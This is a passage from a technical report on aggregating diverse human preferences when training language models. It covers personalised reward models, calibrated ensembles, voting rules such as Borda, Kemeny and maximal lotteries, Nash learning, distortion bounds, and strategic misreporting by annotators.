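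Freedman is mainly interested in values that change over time. Every few years, a developer could ask a new group of people a small selection of the original questions and fit only the group's weights, which is far less work than repeating the whole process. This works unless people start to care about something that none of the original bases represents, which new weights can't express.

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the weighted sum with neural networks. An encoder network reads a set of a user's choices and outputs a probability distribution over a vector z, and a second network scores responses given z. Both are trained to predict the user's choices, with a penalty when the distribution moves far from a default shared by all users. The encoder can then infer z from a new user's choices without further training.

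That penalty can lead to posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution for everyone and the scoring network ignores that output. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in tests of VPL on simulated control tasks. In one task, where users wanted a robot arm to reach different targets, VPL predicted 52% of new choices correctly, barely better than guessing. The paper's own method reached 93% with the same information. The paper also notes that VPL's encoder accepts only a fixed number of choices, so an encoder built to read 30 can't work with only 10. These results come from a competing team and from tasks without text, so they are weak evidence about how VPL performs with language models.

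### Working from anonymous votes

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, don't try to find out who holds which view. They train a small set of reward models, called an ensemble, and give each member j a weight αⱼ. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses,

total weight of the members that score a above b = p(a,b)

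No single set of scores can reproduce the two-to-one majorities from the three rotating rankings, but an equally weighted ensemble with one member for each ranking reproduces them exactly.

An ensemble with one member per annotator would always be calibrated, but it would be huge. A much smaller one can come close. If we draw k annotators at random and use their reward functions, the expected squared error for a pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 members, the typical error is at most 10 percentage points. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble from the win probabilities alone is NP-hard, so computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can do it in every case.

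They therefore build the ensemble one member at a time. The first model learns to match the share of annotators who chose each response. Each later model trains on the errors that the ensemble still makes, and after each addition the algorithm recalculates all the weights. The method needs several votes per pair, which many preference datasets don't have.

The researchers trained ensembles of eight reward models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Two to four members were enough to match the vote shares better than any single reward model that casts one vote per pair. On a 60–40 split, such a model can at best choose the majority's preference, which gives a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16. But an ordinary Bradley–Terry model also predicts a probability for each pair, which could be exactly 60%. The result therefore shows that several votes match a split better than one vote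 does, but not that an ensemble predicts splits better than standard training.

The members of each ensemble ranked responses differently, as a pluralistic system requires. But each later member trains on the errors of earlier ones, so nothing in the procedure makes it resemble an actual person. Matching the split in preferences on every pair also doesn't determine the members' favourite responses. If every pair among a, b and c splits evenly, an ensemble with only the rankings a > b > c and c > b > a is calibrated, and so is one with all six possible rankings. A system that samples a member and gives its favourite response might therefore never give b, or give it a third of the time, depending on which ensemble training produced.

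Kalra and colleagues also use anonymous choices, but they aim to personalise. Their method turns each recorded movement of a robot or vehicle into a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected movement's list from the chosen one's. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which these differences vary most. These directions serve the same purpose as LoRe's bases. A new user answers some comparisons, and the method gives the most weight to the directions that best predict the answers.

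The anonymous choices may contribute little. If a user had chosen the other option, only the sign of the difference would change. PCA uses products of the differences, so the sign cancels except in a correction for their average. When users want opposite things, that average is close to zero, so the directions mostly reflect how the movements vary rather than what people want. Nearly all the information about a new user's preferences then comes from that user's own answers.

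The hardest tests were in a simulated kitchen, where each user wanted a robot to do a particular task, such as opening the microwave. The researchers compared an anonymous version of their method with one that, like VPL, used data showing which annotator made each choice.

| Possible tasks | New choices predicted: identities known | New choices predicted: anonymous | Robot did the right task: identities known | Robot did the right task: anonymous | Robot did the right task: VPL |
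|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 90% | 83% | 33% | 36% |
| 3 | 84% | 83% | 80% | 24% | 13% |
| 4 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 5% | 10% |

With four tasks, removing identities reduced prediction accuracy by only 6 points, but the robot's success rate fell from 66% to 5%. With two tasks, the anonymous version predicted 90% of choices, but its robot did slightly worse than VPL's, whose predictions were no better than guesses. A personalised reward model can therefore look accurate on new comparisons and still produce the wrong behaviour. Kalra and colleagues built on Luo and colleagues' 2025 method for language models. They note that the evaluation of that method focused on predicting choices and didn't include training a system on the personalised scores.

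### When everyone must get the same answer

Personalisation doesn't help when a moderator must either remove a comment or leave it up, or when a public body has to publish one explanation of a rule. A system also needs a default for new users. Even LoRe's shared bases are a compromise, because the fit counts every comparison equally, so the annotators who made the most comparisons influence it most.

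Suppose 60% of users have Ana's tastes and 40% have Tom's, and the model knows both perfectly. The designs would still answer differently:

| Rule | Design | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the score of the worst-off group | MaxMin-RLHF | Mixed, which gives everyone 3 |
| Maximise the weighted average | Jury learning, with seats as weights | Plain, with an average of 3.52 |
| Sample a member by weight | Calibrated ensembles | Detailed 60% of the time, plain 40% |
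| Hold an explicit vote | Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment | Detailed, the favourite of 60% |

In Freedman's version of the vote, a language model writes several different answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The main rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices. Freedman chose it because adding a near-duplicate of an answer doesn't change the outcome. In experiments with simulated annotators from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, changing the jury's make-up or the voting rule could substantially change the winning answer. The advantage over a standard reward model is that people can inspect the jury and the rule, and object to either.

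Voting on rankings ignores how strongly people prefer a response, so Tom's 6.4 doesn't help the plain response. This loses useful information if the personal scores are comparable between people. If they aren't, which is likely when the scores come only from choices, the weighted average of 3.52 may mean very little.

Sampling does not adapt to who is asking. In the grant example, a calibrated ensemble would include the information in 20% of conversations, compared with 2% under reinforcement learning with β = 3, but a low-income student would still miss it four times out of five. Overall, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of users would get the answer they prefer, compared with 80% if the assistant always left the information out. Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling mainly for creative work, where variety is valuable in itself. For advice, they suggest showing answers from several ensemble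 members side by side or merging them into one. If the answers were shown side by side, the low-income student would always see the information.

### Privacy, narrow information and harmful preferences

Jury learning has the most obvious privacy problem. An operator can only include gay jurors if annotators have disclosed their sexual orientation, and Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker might recover such details. They suggest telling annotators about the risk and using differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person. But the noise would do the most damage for rare groups, which panels are partly meant to include. LoRe needs only a pseudonym that links a person's choices, which seems a reasonable compromise given how badly the fully anonymous method performed in the kitchen example. The finished system still has to store something about each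 user, and a list of weights could reveal someone's politics.

Another worry is that people will see only what they already like. Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation can create echo chambers and reinforce biases, and give this as one reason to keep ensembles small. With eight members, a system can't tailor its answers very finely. But a user who always gets the same member still hears only one outlook, and the researchers' experiments measured calibration, not the effects on users over time. Personalisation can also hide useful facts. A system that has learned not to mention grants to richer students would fail a student whose parents have just lost their jobs, unless she thought to tell it.

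Small groups gain when a model shares information between them and larger groups, as the lower errors for Black annotators show. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a model can share too much and erase what is distinctive about a small group. Their test set had ratings from only 54 conservative Hispanic men, for example. The interface does not fill a seat when too few annotators match the description, so the researchers dropped about 4% of the seat descriptions that moderators requested. This is more honest than inventing the missing jurors, but it leaves out some of the people moderators most wanted to add.

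The hardest objection is that some preferences deserve no representation. Gordon and colleagues accept that a panel of racist jurors would produce a racist classifier. They propose publishing each panel's composition so that people affected by its decisions can challenge it. Halpern and colleagues propose automatically removing ensemble members that disagree with annotators much more often than the best possible reward function would. They prove that this need not damage calibration much when few members are so extreme.

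However, this safeguard identifies unpopular views, which may not be harmful. In the grant example, the best possible reward function disagrees with 20% of annotators, and the one that favours including the information disagrees with 80%. If the cutoff were three times the lowest rate, the safeguard would remove the only reward function that represents the low-income students. It could also keep a cruel preference that most annotators shared.

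For the most sensitive topics, Halpern and colleagues therefore prefer that a model give a neutral answer or refuse, rather than mirror the population. Shirali and colleagues likewise think that a single policy for everyone may be better where truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Somebody at the company then has to decide which topics to treat this way. Gordon and colleagues worry that platforms could use a jury to avoid taking positions and to deflect blame, and hold that the organisation that deploys a classifier remains responsible for its decisions.

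## Which other voting rules can be used, and what do they cost?

Pooled comparisons record only win probabilities. A developer with no other data can therefore use only voting rules that give the same result for any two populations with the same win probabilities. Among rules that award points for each place in a ranking, only Borda meets this condition. Instant-runoff voting, which Freedman's juries use, doesn't meet it because the result depends on how many people rank each response first.

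Several other rules do qualify. They are easiest to describe with margins. The margin of a over b is

m(a,b) = p(a,b) − p(b,a)

so if 55% of people choose a, its margin is 0.1. Suppose a beats b by 0.1, b beats c by 0.2 and c beats a by 0.3. These majorities form a cycle, and the rules settle it differently:

| Rule | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Highest average win probability | b and c tie, a last |
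| Copeland | Most majority wins | Three-way tie |
| Maximin | Smallest worst defeat | b, then c, then a |
| Kemeny | The ranking that contradicts the fewest choices | b, then c, then a |
| Maximal lottery | A random choice that no other choice beats on average | a 1/3, b 1/2, c 1/6 |

A developer could postpone choosing a rule by training a model that takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. The developer can then apply any rule in the table to those predictions. But ranking ten responses this way requires 45 predictions instead of ten scores, and ranking 100 requires 4,950.

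### Changing the rule by changing the loss

Fitting free scores to majority labels already gives the Copeland rule. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, keep every answer and change the loss instead. Let Δ be the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Their Soft Kemeny loss for one comparison is

σ(−Δ/τ)

where τ is a positive number that controls how sharp the loss is. As τ shrinks, the loss approaches 1 if the model ranks the rejected response higher and 0 if it doesn't. The total then counts the choices that the model's ranking contradicts, which is what the Kemeny rule minimises. In the colour example, the ranking blue, red, green contradicts 4 of the 15 votes, while red, blue, green contradicts 5, so blue comes first.

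An and colleagues prove that as τ approaches zero, the best fits lead to the ranking with the fewest contradictions among those the model can produce. But training may not find the best fit. When the model ranks a pair wrongly by a wide margin, the slope of the loss is nearly zero, just as it is for a pair ranked correctly by a wide margin, so training makes almost no correction to a serious mistake. For example, if the rejected response leads by 5τ, the slope is about 0.007/τ, compared with 0.993/τ for a Bradley–Terry loss on the same scale. Some difficulty of this kind is unavoidable because finding an exact Kemeny ranking is NP-hard.

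Their second loss, Soft Copeland, is

−s(Δ) + (λ/2)Δ², with s(Δ) = tanh[k(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)]

For large k, s is close to 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the size of the score gap. The second term keeps the scores finite.

Despite its name, this loss doesn't seem to implement the Copeland rule. If a has margin m over b, the average loss for the pair is −m s(Δ) + (λ/2)Δ², where Δ is now a's lead over b. Large majorities therefore count for more than small ones, while Copeland counts all majorities equally. When s is nearly a step and λ is negligible, the best fit is the Kemeny ranking, which would put b first in the cycle above, where Copeland gives a tie. When λ is large enough to keep all the gaps small, s is nearly a straight line and the best fit follows the Borda order. The paper proves a limit theorem about Copeland scores, but those scores count wins in the model's own ranking rather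 than among the annotators' majorities, so the theorem would hold for any strict ranking.

The paper's experiments used synthetic preferences over 5, 7 or 9 alternatives, each with its own free score. Soft Copeland reliably found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable. This doesn't show which rule it follows, because Copeland and Kemeny both rank a Condorcet winner first.

The ranking learned with the Bradley–Terry loss was far from the Kemeny ranking in every setting, even when the preferences came from transitive utilities. This is surprising because Borda and Kemeny produce the same ranking when win probabilities rise with the gap in utility, so a well-fitted model should have recovered it. Incomplete training or sampling noise may account for some of the difference that the paper attributes to the voting rule.

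Ge and colleagues' method ranks responses by Copeland score as far as a linear model allows, and never reverses a unanimous preference. It doesn't use a new loss. At each step, it checks whether any weights could produce the ranking, so it can't simply replace the loss in ordinary gradient training.

### How often do majorities form a cycle?

Copeland, maximin, Kemeny and maximal lotteries all choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, so the choice among these rules matters most when there isn't. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) treats the probability of a cycle separately from the probability that no response beats all the others. The distinction is useful because a cycle among three poor responses makes a consistent ranking impossible but doesn't affect which answer to give.

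Both probabilities depend on how we assume people's preferences arise. The simplest assumption is that each annotator's ranking is drawn independently, with every ranking equally likely. Three annotators who rank three responses then produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. With a very large number of annotators, the figure is 8.8%. The chance of a cycle rises quickly with the number of responses. Thirty responses can be divided into ten groups of three, each with an independent 8.8% chance of a cycle, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 60%. With 100 responses, it is at least 95%. The chance that no response beats all the others grows more slowly, reaching 49% with ten responses.

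These figures rest on the extreme assumption that one annotator's ranking can't be used to predict another's. If 5% of annotators instead share one ranking and the other 95% rank at random, every margin shifts about 5 points towards the shared ranking. With 100,000 annotators, chance moves a margin by only about 0.3 points, so cycles practically disappear. Cycles also can't occur when an odd number of annotators have single-peaked preferences, as in the example of short, medium and long summaries.

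Cycles are therefore more plausible among jokes of similar quality than among answers, some of which contain errors. Having few labels can make cycles seem more common than they are. With one label per pair, the colour example often produced cycles that were absent from the population's majority preferences.

### A lottery that no response beats

When majority preferences form a cycle, a majority would prefer another answer to any fixed choice. A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing at random. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Kreweras and its systematic development to Fishburn.

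The probabilities come from a game. Two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice. The first player receives the margin of their response over the second player's, and the second player loses the same amount. A player who always names b loses 0.1 each time to an opponent who names a, so players benefit from being unpredictable. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the responses so that a player who draws from it loses nothing on average, whatever the opponent does. This makes it an equilibrium strategy of the game, and linear programming can find one.

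With a cycle of three, each response gets a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Here the margins are 0.2 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.1 for c, which gives 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The lottery breaks even against every response:

against a: ½ × (−0.1) + ⅙ × 0.3 = 0

against b: ⅓ × 0.1 + ⅙ × (−0.2) = 0

against c: ⅓ × (−0.3) + ½ × 0.2 = 0

In the colour example, the lottery picks blue every time, whether or not green is an option. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule them out because it requires a collective ranking, and a lottery isn't a ranking.

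Unlike a calibrated ensemble, a maximal lottery doesn't represent minorities in proportion to their size. In the grant example, an 80% majority favors leaving the information out, so the lottery gives that option a probability of 100%, as it would with a 51% majority.

Inside a cycle, gaining support can also lower an option's chance of winning the lottery. Suppose some people change their minds in favour of b, so that its margin over c rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and b loses no support elsewhere. The probabilities of a, b and c become 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, so the chance of b falls from 50% to 43%. This happens because c now does worse, which makes a safer to play, and a beats b.

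Users may object to the randomness. Language models already vary their wording from one conversation to the next, but a lottery can also vary the substance of the answer. That is welcome when someone asks for a story, but harder to defend when two people ask whether to see a doctor and get opposite advice because the annotators' majority preferences happened to form a cycle.

Lotteries handle near-duplicates better than Borda does, but not perfectly. With a lottery, adding the clumsy copy Y′ does not put Y ahead of X, because X still beats both. Adding exact copies of an answer never changes the total probability that the answer and its copies receive. But Halpern and colleagues warn that a near-copy can change the lottery however close it is to the original. The risk is greatest near a tie. If X and Y split people exactly evenly, a lottery may give each a probability of one half. If a slightly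 better-worded X′ is then added and wins 50.1% of choices against each of them, X′ gets all the probability and Y gets none, even though almost nobody cares about the change in wording.

### How Nash learning trains towards the lottery

No one can list every response that a language model might write, so linear programming isn't practical for open-ended text. Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Munos and colleagues, approaches the same equilibrium through training. It replaces the reward model with a preference model that reads two responses together, and so can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The language model then plays against itself. It generates several responses to a prompt, the preference model compares them, and training raises the probability of those that win more often. The next round uses responses from the updated model.

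In practice there is also a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the equilibrium of the penalised game,

new(a) ∝ old(a) × e^(β w(a))

where w(a) is the chance that people prefer a to a response drawn from the new model. RLHF has the same formula with a fixed score in place of w(a).

In the colour example, red has a higher average win probability than blue only while green makes up more than a fifth of the opponents. Green loses to both, so self-play makes it rarer. Once green falls below a fifth of the model's answers, blue has the higher win probability and training starts to favour blue over red. Training against a fixed set of opponents would keep rewarding red for beating green, even after the model had stopped giving that answer.

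*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, IPO, which trains a model to win against a fixed distribution of responses. Its target is each response's average win probability against that distribution, which is a Borda score. Using pairwise preferences directly therefore doesn't avoid Borda unless the opposing responses also change.

Training is harder when the opponent keeps changing. Suppose preferences form a cycle in which a beats b, c beats a, and b beats c. If the model mostly answers b, training favours a. Once a is common, it favours c, and then b again. The model may keep circling, with only its average behaviour over many rounds settling down. Cai and colleagues distinguish algorithms with guarantees about this average from those whose final model is guaranteed to converge. The second guarantee is more useful, because deploying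 the average would require keeping many versions of the model or training another to imitate the mixture.

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the best payoff that any opponent can get against the policy, minus the worst payoff that the policy can get against any opponent. For a model that always answers b, these are 0.55 and 0.45, so the gap is 0.10. At equilibrium, the gap is zero. Finding a strong opponent proves that a policy is exploitable, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it isn't, because nobody can search through every possible opposing language model.

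Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons of colours per dataset. They compared ordinary RLHF with SPO, a self-play method from the same family as Nash learning.

| Simulated population | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two prefer red to blue, three prefer blue to red | Blue | Blue |
| The same five people, with green added | Red | Blue |
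| Three people with rotating rankings | One colour, green in this run | Each colour about a third of the time |

Except in the last cell, each method gave the colour shown with a probability close to 1. The results match the theory closely, but the task had only one prompt and three possible answers, so it didn't test the main practical difficulty, which is finding a good opponent among countless possible texts.

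### How much average utility can a rule lose?

None of these rules can reliably find the response with the highest average utility from pooled choices, because no method can. Distortion measures how badly a method can fail. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define it as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the best achievable average utility, and that no larger fraction is guaranteed.

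They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that choices are noisy:

P(a chosen over b) = σ(η(u(a) − u(b)))

The number η measures how sharply choices follow utilities. (It is written β in the paper, but β already stands for the strength of reinforcement learning in this report.) Someone who values a at 1 and b at 0 chooses a over b 73% of the time when η = 1 and 99.3% of the time when η = 5.

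If each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η)

even with unlimited data. This is about η/2 when η is large. Maximal lotteries and Nash learning reach the bound exactly. Borda's distortion is at most the square of the same expression, and for large η it is at least about η. Where it lies between η and η² is unknown.

| η | Best possible guarantee, which Nash learning attains | Upper bound for Borda |
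|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The bound comes from the curve in the choice formula. If the formula were linear, weak and strong preferences would have the same influence on the votes per unit of utility. At η = 5, a very small gap in utility raises the chance of choosing the better response by 1.25 per unit of utility, while a gap of one full unit raises it from 50% to 99.3%, or only 0.493 per unit. Weak preferences therefore have up to 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times as much influence per unit of utility as strong ones.

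A version of the grant example comes close to the worst case. Suppose 19.9% of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80.1% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At η = 5, every pair splits 50–50, because the minority's near-certain votes for a cancel out the majority's slight leaning against it. The data therefore don't distinguish response a from the others. With many responses to choose from, a rule will almost certainly pick a different one, with an average utility of 0.08. Response a has an average utility of 0.199, which is 2.48 times as high. Making the majority's preference weaker brings the ratio up to 2.53.

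Collecting several comparisons from each person could in principle reveal the minority, because the same people would keep choosing response a. But the bound still holds for any rule that gives at most an even share of the probability to a response that loses to every other by majority vote. Borda and maximal lotteries are both rules of this kind, so a developer would need a rule that uses the links between a person's answers.

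The proof that Nash learning attains the bound is short. Write U for average utility. At η = 5, the two slopes give the inequality

p(a,b) − ½ ≤ 1.25 U(a) − 0.493 U(b)

for any two responses, and it also holds for random choices among responses. A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against everything, including the response with the highest average utility. The left side is then at least zero when a is the lottery and b is that response, so U(b)/U(a) is at most 1.25/0.493 = 2.53. Borda's winner need not beat the best response directly. The proof for Borda has to compare each of them with the other responses, which uses the inequality twice and squares the ratio.

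These limits don't depend on the number of responses. If choices had no noise, every randomised rule's distortion would grow at least as fast as the square root of that number, and Borda's would be infinite. Noise helps because it makes the win probabilities partly reflect how strongly people feel.

### When a KL limit makes RLHF much worse

So far the rules could choose any response. Gölz and colleagues prove that once a KL limit applies, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. DPO has the same problem. Here is a version of their example at η = 5:

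| Response | Value to 97% | Value to 3% | Average utility | Share choosing it over c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – |

Suppose c appears about 150 times as often as a or b in the comparisons, so the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how they do against c. Response b does slightly better because of the 3% who love it, so it scores higher than a. Without a KL limit this wouldn't matter, because c has the highest score and is also the best response. But if the starting model almost never produces c and is equally likely to produce a or b, a moderate limit lets training favor a or b but not reach c. RLHF then favors b, although a is worth more than six times as much on average. A similar example with η = 10, a minority of 0.02%, and c even more common gives a ratio of about 500.

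Nash learning would compare a directly with b, and 71% of people choose a. Its guarantee of 2.53 at η = 5 still holds, now measured against the best policy within the same KL distance of the starting model. But the direct comparison requires data on a against b, and only about one comparison in 11,000 would pair them. The finite-sample version of the guarantee gets weaker as the rarest response in the data gets rarer.

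The example also requires the compared responses to differ greatly from what the starting model writes. This might happen when a developer trains on an old public dataset. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the developer avoids this mismatch by sampling the responses from the starting model.

### Do the guarantees matter in practice?

A rule can have a better worst-case guarantee than another and still usually do worse. In the colour example, blue is the Condorcet winner, so Nash learning chooses it. But by Maskin's argument about intensity, red has the higher expected utility, so Borda does better here by choosing red, even though its worst-case guarantee is weaker. A developer who knows which preferences are typical would do better to compare the rules on those preferences than on their worst cases.

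The size of the guarantee also depends on η, which nobody has measured for the populations that matter here. If annotators choose noisily, η is low and the two rules have nearly the same guarantee. At η = 1, the figures are 1.08 and at most 1.17. If annotators' choices follow their utilities closely, η is high and even the best rule guarantees little. At η = 10, Nash learning could still lose four fifths of the achievable utility. The analysis also assumes that everyone has the same η, as do Aiyer and Shao.

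Ratios also depend on where zero is set. In the version of the grant example with a 2.48-fold loss, adding 1 to every utility reduces the ratio to about 1.11, even though everyone's choices and the differences in utility between responses stay the same. (The utilities would then lie outside the range the theorem assumes.) The 2.53 is useful for comparing rules under the same assumptions, but it doesn't mean that users of a deployed system lose 60% of its value.

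Evidence from real disagreement would help more, but An and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic preferences, as did Maura-Rivero and colleagues, and the results of Gölz and colleagues are theoretical. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point to earlier papers that compare Nash learning with RLHF. Such comparisons usually measure how often judges prefer one model's answers to the other's. Nash learning trains for this win rate, so a higher one would show that the training worked, not that average utility had risen. To test the claim about utility, researchers would need an independent measure of how much each answer was worth to the people who received it.

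## Can annotators gain by misreporting their preferences?

So far we have assumed that annotators answer honestly, but in the colour example some would do better to lie. Two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green, so a standard reward model puts red first. The blue supporters can change this by pretending to prefer green to red.

| Blue supporters who report blue, green, red | Wins for red | Wins for blue | Wins for green | First place |
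|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | 2 | Red |
| One | 6 | 6 | 3 | Red and blue tie |
| Two | 5 | 6 | 4 | Blue |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 5 | Blue |

When two annotators lie, blue's fitted score goes from 0.31 below red's to 0.27 above it. Neither lies about blue, because its supporters already choose it every time. They can help it further only by choosing green over red when comparing those two.

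The recorded choices don't show whether anyone lied. The two red supporters may really like green second best. But if they prefer blue to green, honest answers would have given blue 8 wins and red 7, so they put red first by falsely ranking blue last.

If both sides lie, nearly everyone can end up worse off. Suppose 50 people like red best and 50 like blue best, all of them put green last, and one more person ranks green first, red second and blue last. With honest answers, red wins. If each group falsely ranks the other's favourite last, green gets 102 wins, red 101 and blue 100, so green wins even though 100 of the 101 people like it least.

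### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies

A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that when voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules that pick one winner without using chance are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also use Gibbard's extension of this theorem to rules that involve chance. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a random mixture of dictatorships and rules that only ever choose between two fixed options.

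Replacing Borda therefore can't remove the problem in general, but it can in particular cases. In the colour example, blue wins under the Copeland rule when everyone answers honestly, and the two red supporters can't prevent this because a majority ranks blue first. With some other sets of rankings, someone would have a reason to lie under Copeland too.

The theorem guarantees that someone can gain by lying under some set of rankings, but not that such cases are common, that the gain is large, or that a real person could find the right lie. With thousands of annotators, changing the result can require many people to lie. If we scale the colour example up to 5,000 people, red leads blue by 7,000 wins to 6,000 and each lie takes one win from red, so more than 1,000 of the 3,000 blue supporters would have to lie. If each person saw only one pair, more than a third of the blue supporters who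 saw red against green would have to lie. They would also need to know that red was blue's main rival, because if it were green, the same lie could help green win. And an annotator comparing two texts has to guess how the answer will affect scores for responses that nobody has written yet.

However, each annotator often has more influence than this. In HH-RLHF, 28 people made most of the choices, and a few of them acting together could have changed the data substantially.

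With only two options, the theorem doesn't apply and majority voting is strategyproof, so no student in the grant example can gain by lying about whether to include the information.

Strategyproofness can also greatly reduce average utility. Suppose each of k annotators has a private favourite, worth 1 to that person and nothing to anyone else, and another response is worth 0.99 to everyone. A dictator, even one drawn at random, picks their own favourite, which has an average utility of 1/k. Rules that choose between two fixed options will usually miss the shared response if it could have been any of many responses. Kleine Buening and colleagues use cases like this to prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average utility, even with unlimited data. With 1,000 annotators, that is 0.1%. Such cases require almost everyone to have a different favourite,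 so typical losses could be much smaller.

### Exaggerating to a method that measures intensity

Lying can be more rewarding when a method estimates how strongly each person feels. In one of the paper's examples, response a scores ½ on each of two features, and response b scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. One annotator values only the first feature and another only the second. With honest reports, a has the higher total utility, 1 against ¾. If the first annotator claims to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, a's reported total falls to ½ and b wins. The first annotator's true utility rises from ½ to ¾. The researchers show that a similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group.

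A single annotator who lies can do far more damage than this. Suppose 100 annotators value a at 0.01 each and b at 0, while one other values b at 0.001 and a at 0. If that one annotator claims to value b at 1.01, a method that maximises total reported utility picks b, and the true total drops from 1 to 0.001. The lie works because the method lets one annotator report as much utility as a hundred others combined. Rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range would stop this lie, but would also hide real differences in how much people have at stake.

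### Taking the median annotator

As a remedy, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose fitting a separate linear model to each annotator and taking the median weight for each feature. Suppose five annotators give length the weights −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 0.6, which favours longer responses. If the first annotator claims −10, the mean becomes −1, which favours shorter ones. The median is 1 in both cases. The first annotator could change the median only by claiming a weight above 1, which would make it favour longer responses even more.

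The method makes the strong assumptions that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the language model can set each feature independently, for example by making a response longer without making it less clear. Training then pushes each feature as far up or down as it will go, depending on the sign of its median weight, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

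If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, lying would never pay. When the developer has to estimate them from n comparisons per annotator, the possible gain from lying is at most proportional to

κ √(d/n)

ignoring logarithmic terms. Here d is the number of features, and κ is larger when an annotator's comparisons say little about some of the ways the model could behave. Halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons per person.

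The bound on the loss of average utility has two parts, roughly proportional to √(d/k) and k√(d/n), where d is the number of features, k is the number of annotators, and n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes. The second part grows with the number of annotators unless each one also makes many more comparisons. With 10 features and 1,000 annotators, bringing k√(d/n) down to 1 would take 10 million comparisons from each person, while the median annotator in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations. Real losses may be far below the bound, but the bound doesn't rule out large losses at realistic sizes.

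The first part vanishes as annotators are added only if the median approaches the mean, which requires the population's median and mean to be equal. The paper relies on this but doesn't list it as an assumption. In the grant example, the median value of the information is −1, although the mean is 1.2, so the median method would leave the information out however many students took part.

### Charging annotators for their influence

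Park and colleagues propose using payments to discourage misreporting. Each annotator reports a probability for each answer instead of choosing one, and the system combines the reports. Some ways of combining them are easy to exploit. Suppose there are two answers, and the system takes the lowest probability anyone gives each one and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one annotator honestly gives the first answer 60% and everyone else gives it 20%, the combined result is 33%. By claiming 87% instead, that annotator can raise the result to 60%, which matches their own opinion, no matter how many other annotators there are.

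Their mechanism instead picks the result with the smallest total distance from the reports, and charges each annotator for the extra distance their report causes for the others. For example, if three annotators put 20%, 20% and 80% on the first answer, and we measure distance by squared differences, the result is the mean, 40%.

| Third annotator's report | Result | Distance from their true opinion | Charge | Total cost to them |
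|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 40% | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.240 |
| 100% | 47% | 0.111 | 0.142 | 0.253 |

Without the charge, an annotator would gain by exaggerating. The charge is set so that adding it to the annotator's own distance from the result gives everyone's combined distance from the result, minus an amount that the annotator can't affect. The system minimises the combined distance between the result and the reports, so the annotator does best by reporting honestly.

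This mechanism loses nothing by its own measure, which is closeness to people's true opinions. One version, which takes the geometric mean of everyone's probabilities, also recovers average utility if each person's probabilities are proportional to e^utility. This condition is demanding because annotators must report finely graded probabilities on a common scale.

One problem with the charges is that annotators pay more for honestly disagreeing than for honestly agreeing. The third annotator pays 0.08 and the other two pay 0.02 each, so in the grant example the low-income students would probably pay the most. The mechanism also assumes that annotators care about the result. An otherwise honest annotator who cares only about money would misreport because of the charges, since reporting 20% like the others reduces the charge to zero. Park and colleagues suggest that regulators could impose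 the charges as taxes or that companies could adjust annotators' pay, but their experiments don't test either idea.

A scheme by Hao and Duan, listed in Cai and colleagues' survey, avoids payments by gradually giving more weight to the most accurate annotators. This makes sense for questions of fact, but matters of taste have no correct answer to measure accuracy against.

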